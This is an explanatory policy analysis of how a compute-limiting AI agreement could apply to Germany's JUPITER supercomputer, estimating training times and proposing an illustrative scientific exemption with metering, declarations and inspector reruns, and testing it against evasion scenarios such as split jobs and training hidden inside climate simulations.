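JUPITER, the supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, would be a hard case for any agreement that limits AI training, because scientists use it for both simulation and AI. Its operator, Forschungszentrum Jülich, planned about 6,000 nodes (linked computers) with four Nvidia Grace-Hopper chips each (von St. Vieth, 2025, *JUPITER*). *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling*, by Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Jülich, reports that the machine now has 5,884 nodes and 23,536 chips. It was the fifth-fastest machine on the TOP500 list in November 2026 (TOP500, *JUPITER Booster*).

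### Thirty hours to a banned run

Each of JUPITER's chips is about as fast as an H100, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, give a peak for the whole machine that matches this figure. If a training run achieves 40 percent of the peak, the sum is:

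23,536 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (9.3 × 10¹⁸) = 107,000 seconds, or about 30 hours

30 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = 0.34 percent

A run at the ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore take about a third of one percent of the machine's time in a year, though this depends heavily on the software.

| Assumption | FLOP per second | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
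|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak, as in the AI draft | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 12 hours |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak | 9.3 × 10¹⁸ | 30 hours |
| Fastest measured speed of a weather model, on 20,480 chips | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 70 hours |

The last row comes from BEAST, a weather model that Kieckhefen and colleagues built. They measured that speed in a short test of a large version, then trained a smaller version in full on 1,536 chips. The full training took about 279 hours, which comes to about 7 × 10²² FLOP at the speed they report.

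A limit that converts chip-hours to FLOP at the draft's assumed speed can greatly overstate how much computation a run performed. BEAST's training used about 428,000 chip-hours, which would convert to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 20 times what the run actually performed. Lucie 7B, an open language model trained on the French public machine Jean Zay, would also be overcounted. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 chip-hours, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the draft's speed. A common rule of thumb, which allows six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, gives only about 10²³ FLOP.

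A limit in chip-hours would therefore treat both models as banned. Counting operations is fairer for declared runs, where inspectors can calculate the total from the model's size and data. Chip-hours are more useful for undeclared jobs, where inspectors know only how long the chips were busy and should assume the worst.

### An illustrative exemption

The clauses below are an illustration written for this reference, and no government or researcher has proposed them. They assume an agreement with the thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so runs below 10²² FLOP are unrestricted and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are banned. For runs within its limits, the exemption would replace the draft's requirement that inspectors approve each run.

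1. **Permitted purposes.** The facility may train models on weather, climate, molecular, materials, physics and astronomy data, starting from random weights or another exempt model. The models may not produce ordinary language or computer code, and text in the training data may account for at most 10²² FLOP of a run. Ten times as much would be enough to train Lucie 7B, while a tenth could rule out datasets with written labels.
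2. **Registered facility.** Exempt training may use only the 23,536 registered chips at Jülich, and at most 2,400 of them at once, however short the run. The whole machine could finish a banned run in about a day, while 240 chips would have needed more than ten weeks to train BEAST.
3. **Limit for each run.** A model may use at most 3 × 10²³ FLOP, including all earlier training of the weights it started from. Ten times as much would be enough to train DeepSeek-V3, while a tenth would have stopped BEAST.
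4. **Annual cap.** All exempt training apart from observed runs may use at most 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in any 12 months. A cap ten times larger would let a cheat who pooled it reach thirty times the ban threshold, while a single run could use up a cap ten times smaller.
5. **Declarations.** The operator declares the code, data, size and dates of each run above 10²² FLOP at least 14 days before it starts, and reports the computation used afterwards. Inspectors could hardly read the code in a day and a half, while 140 days is longer than most applicants wait for time on the machine.
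6. **Metering.** Sealed meters record the use of every chip and pause any project whose unregistered jobs have used 28,000 chip-hours, and inspectors rerun ten minutes of three randomly chosen jobs a day. A limit of 280,000 chip-hours would let a banned run finish, while 2,800 would stop an unregistered simulation on the whole machine after seven minutes.
7. **Observed large runs.** With 90 days' notice and observers present, the facility may carry out one run of up to 10²⁵ FLOP in any 12 months, on any number of chips. At 10²⁶ FLOP a run would occupy the whole machine for four months, while a ceiling of 10²⁴ would exclude models the size of Evo 2.
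8. **Proof of need.** Before any run above 10²³ FLOP, the team trains smaller versions with 3 percent of the planned computation and shows that accuracy is still improving. Trials at 30 percent would add almost a third to the cost, while trials at 0.3 percent would probably be too small to predict how the full model will perform.
9. **Review date.** The agreement's technical body reviews every number after 12 months. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, limits left alone for ten years would allow nearly 60,000 times as much, while a review every five weeks would change the rules faster than scientists could plan.

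The limits on chips and on annual computation are reasonably consistent. If every exempt model were as slow to train as BEAST, 2,400 chips would take about ten months to reach the annual cap. Even with a large observed run, exempt training would be less than 5 percent of the computation JUPITER could perform in a year at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak.

The yearly review also needs a method. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel should adjust limits when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. They would add a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. For this exemption, the tests would have to measure language and reasoning as well as weather forecasting, because the other parties mainly fear that someone will use the allowance for general-purpose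 AI.

### Splitting one run into many jobs

Suppose a group wants to train a language model with 10²⁴ FLOP and submits the work as about a hundred jobs, each slightly under 10²² FLOP. On 2,400 chips, each job would take about three hours, and none would need a declaration on its own.

The number of jobs wouldn't look suspicious, because supercomputer users routinely split long runs into several jobs. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUWELS* (2021), an introduction to an earlier machine, lists a limit of 24 hours for ordinary jobs and six hours for users with little or no remaining allocation. BEAST's training would have needed at least 12 jobs under that rule.

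The per-run limit covers this case because it applies to the total training behind a set of weights. When the second job started from the first job's final weights, about three hours into the scheme, the facility's software would find matching fingerprints, and an inspector would see an undeclared run on course to exceed 10²² FLOP. The inspector would have the fingerprints, the job records and the saved weights. Using several accounts wouldn't hide the run, since the fingerprints would still match.

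The group might label its jobs as data analysis so that the software takes no fingerprints. If it left the jobs unregistered, the meters would pause the project after 28,000 chip-hours, or about 12 hours on 2,400 chips. Ten cooperating projects could each stop just short of that limit and together finish a banned run. Inspectors would then have to rely on their daily random reruns, which are also the main defence against false simulations.

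### Hiding training inside a simulation

JUPITER has legitimate scientific jobs large enough to hide almost any prohibited computation. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) describes plans to simulate 13 months of the Earth's climate at a resolution of 1.25 kilometres, using code prepared for JUPITER and similar machines. An exemption for scientific computing has to keep such work practical.

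Suppose the operator registers a job on 2,400 chips as a climate simulation but uses it to train a language model. Registration prevents the automatic pause, and the banned run takes about 12 days at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, or 5 days at the draft's faster speed. Inspectors choose jobs to rerun with probability proportional to each job's chip-hours, so each choice has about a one-in-ten chance of picking the false job. With three choices a day, they would have a 98 percent chance of picking it within 12 days and a 79 percent chance within 5 days.

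The inspector's main evidence would be a failed rerun, or the lack of any saved states to start one from. The precision of the chips' arithmetic would be a second clue. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025) puts JUPITER at about 10¹⁸ operations per second on a standard 64-bit test and more than 4 × 10¹⁹ in 8-bit arithmetic. Climate programs mostly use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, so the inspector would have reason to ask about heavy 8-bit work in a climate job. It wouldn't be proof, because some scientists use shorter numbers to save time.

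Training that runs alongside genuine work is harder to detect. BEAST's full training achieved less than 5 percent of its chips' 16-bit peak, partly because many of its calculations need numbers longer than 16 bits. A cheat could claim the same low efficiency and use the spare capacity for hidden training. If the hidden training reached 35 percent of the peak, 1,536 chips could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP on it during a run as long as BEAST's. Rerunning the declared program would produce the right weights, and the only sign of cheating might be that the rerun took less time than the original.

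Timing is also uncertain evidence on a shared machine. Raffi and colleagues found that a job's placement and traffic from other jobs can strongly affect training speed. To study this, they wrote a program that sends the same kinds of messages between chips as AI training does, but waits instead of doing the arithmetic. An alarm based only on network traffic would flag this harmless experiment. Power meters would help, because waiting chips use less electricity than busy ones.

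*Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026) matches measured power use on JUPITER to stages of training, but the researchers had marked in the program when each stage began, which someone hiding a run would not do. Using the data passing between chips to confirm that a machine did only the declared work is an unsolved problem, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months. Undeclared work hidden in a real job on JUPITER could therefore go unnoticed for weeks, and a small amount might never be detected.

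### Inflating the stated need

A research ministry could ask for the full annual cap when its scientists need a third of it. A single team could claim that a DNA model needs 10²⁵ FLOP when 2 × 10²⁴ would do. Either could then use the surplus to practise methods that also work for general-purpose AI.

For a single run, the proof-of-need clause should expose the exaggeration before training starts. If the trial models stop improving well below the planned size, reviewers can approve a smaller run. A dishonest team could train the smallest models badly to make the larger ones look much better, but inspectors could check for this by repeating the trials. Repeating them would take about a day on 256 chips for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but more than a month for an observed run of 10²⁵, so inspectors could repeat only some of the trials for the larger run.

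Inspectors would take longer to find the ministry's exaggeration. After a year, they could compare the declared plans with the metered use and reduce the next allowance if records showed unused computing time or finished models that nobody used in research.

Reviewers would also have to decide which scientific benefits justify extra computation. Most weather models learn a single value for each weight, but BEAST learns a range of possible values and tries 96 random samples from those ranges at each training step. This takes much more computation, but Kieckhefen and colleagues report that the forecasts are competitive with those of a leading AI model and come with better estimates of how wrong they might be. A reviewer who looked only at average accuracy might call the extra computation unnecessary, although a good estimate of uncertainty can matter a great deal to someone deciding whether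 to evacuate a coast.

### Taking the whole machine for two days

A government might also ignore the exemption and openly order its engineers to train a model on every chip for two days. The chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the draft's faster speed. The second figure is more than DeepSeek-V3's training took.

The metering clause would detect this fastest, pausing the job after about 70 minutes and at most 10²³ FLOP. If engineers disconnected the meters first, inspectors would still have the records up to that point, and every other user of JUPITER could confirm that their own work had stopped.

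If the government overrode the pause, others would have about half a day to a day to respond before the run passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose initially giving inspectors continuing physical access to monitored chips, so the inspectors might see what was happening, but a government willing to break the agreement could also expel them.

Poor software might delay the run more than inspectors could. At BEAST's fastest measured speed, two days would yield only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A government that wanted a faster run would need to test its software on most of the machine first, which is the main reason to apply the 2,400-chip limit even to short runs. Without the limit, a team could run tests on 20,480 chips for about 40 minutes at that speed and still stay below the 10²² FLOP that the draft leaves unrestricted.

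### What it costs an honest user

The exemption would probably add little delay for a team like BEAST's, because the team could file its 14-day declaration, or even the 90-day notice for an observed run, while it waited for a decision on its application for computing time. *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech computing centre IT4Innovations, says applicants for Europe's shared machines wait up to three weeks for a decision on small development projects, four months for regular access and six months for the largest allocations. A team that changed its plans after winning its time would be delayed by two weeks, or three months for an observed run.

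Much of the paperwork already exists. The European call for the largest allocations, which covers JUPITER, requires applicants to justify both their need for the time and their ability to use it, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call*. PC2's *Call for Proposals for NHR-Large Projects* explains that some German university centres send projects above 100,000 chip-hours a year to scientific reviewers, but accept a much shorter description if another recognised body has already reviewed the project. An AI inspectorate could also accept existing reviews and ask only for what is missing, chiefly the trial models and a list of the training data. JUPITER already has software for scheduling jobs and reporting on them, according to slides from Forschungszentrum Jülich, but inspectors would still need separate meters because the operator controls that software.

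Disclosing their work would hurt some users much more than others. BEAST learned from a public record of past weather, so its team would mainly reveal unpublished code to foreign inspectors a few months early. A company could lose much more, and JUPITER's AI service is open to start-ups and industrial firms, according to Fraunhofer's *Europe's AI Booster*. Simulation groups that never train a model would also have to let inspectors rerun their programs. The daily reruns would take at most about 2 percent of the machine's time. Thirty reruns a day would detect much more but could take a fifth of the machine's time.

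The exemption would still leave some good work restricted or banned. Kieckhefen and colleagues could have tested BEAST on 20,480 chips only as the year's one observed run. The exemption would not help public language models. Lucie would need foreign inspectors' approval under the draft's ordinary rules. *Apertus* (2025) describes open language models for many languages, trained on the Swiss public supercomputer Alps. The larger model has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would ban a new model like it.

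### A small separate machine

A country could instead buy a separate cluster of 256 chips for all exempt training and keep that work off JUPITER. Operators already separate some AI work. According to heise online's *JUPITER*, Jülich's AI service is due to get its own module for running finished models, although that module isn't meant for training.

Such a cluster would need between 46 and 114 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on the software, so inspectors and distrustful neighbours would have weeks to notice a seizure. Countries without a large machine could afford the cluster and would have only one small site to open to inspection. Simulation groups on JUPITER would have a simpler rule, under which any training run above 10²² FLOP on the large machine is a violation, but they would still have to accept meters and reruns.

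Most AI researchers would be worse off. BEAST would have taken about ten weeks to train on 256 chips, so the cluster could train only five such models a year. Ten German teams won AI time on JUPITER in a national competition (Fraunhofer IAIS, *JUPITER selects first AI projects*, November 2025). A cluster this size could leave half of such a group waiting until the following year.

### An exemption for every listed science centre

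The agreement could also list recognised science centres and let them train whatever they like. This would be best for their users and administrators, who would have no new forms to fill in and nothing to disclose. Projects such as Lucie and Apertus could continue, as could the work of the Bonn team, one of the ten winners, on computer vision, robotics and generative AI.

Exempting a list of science centres would be bad for the other parties under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. JUPITER, Alps, Italy's Leonardo and Finland's LUMI could together perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, based on the speeds that Raffi and colleagues list. That is enough for more than 500 runs at the ban threshold. Companies can get time on several of these machines, so the list would also exempt a good deal of commercial AI.

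A much higher training limit would change the comparison. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects the limits in eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them ban training above a set size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Even at the draft's faster speed, JUPITER would have to run continuously for more than 16 months to reach 10²⁷. Under a ban at that level, exempting listed centres would be fairly safe for machines of this size, and the detailed clauses would mostly waste scientists' time. But one of the two proposals with that limit also bans computing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which is less than half of JUPITER's 16-bit peak. If that ban covered scientific machines, JUPITER would need an exemption to operate at all.
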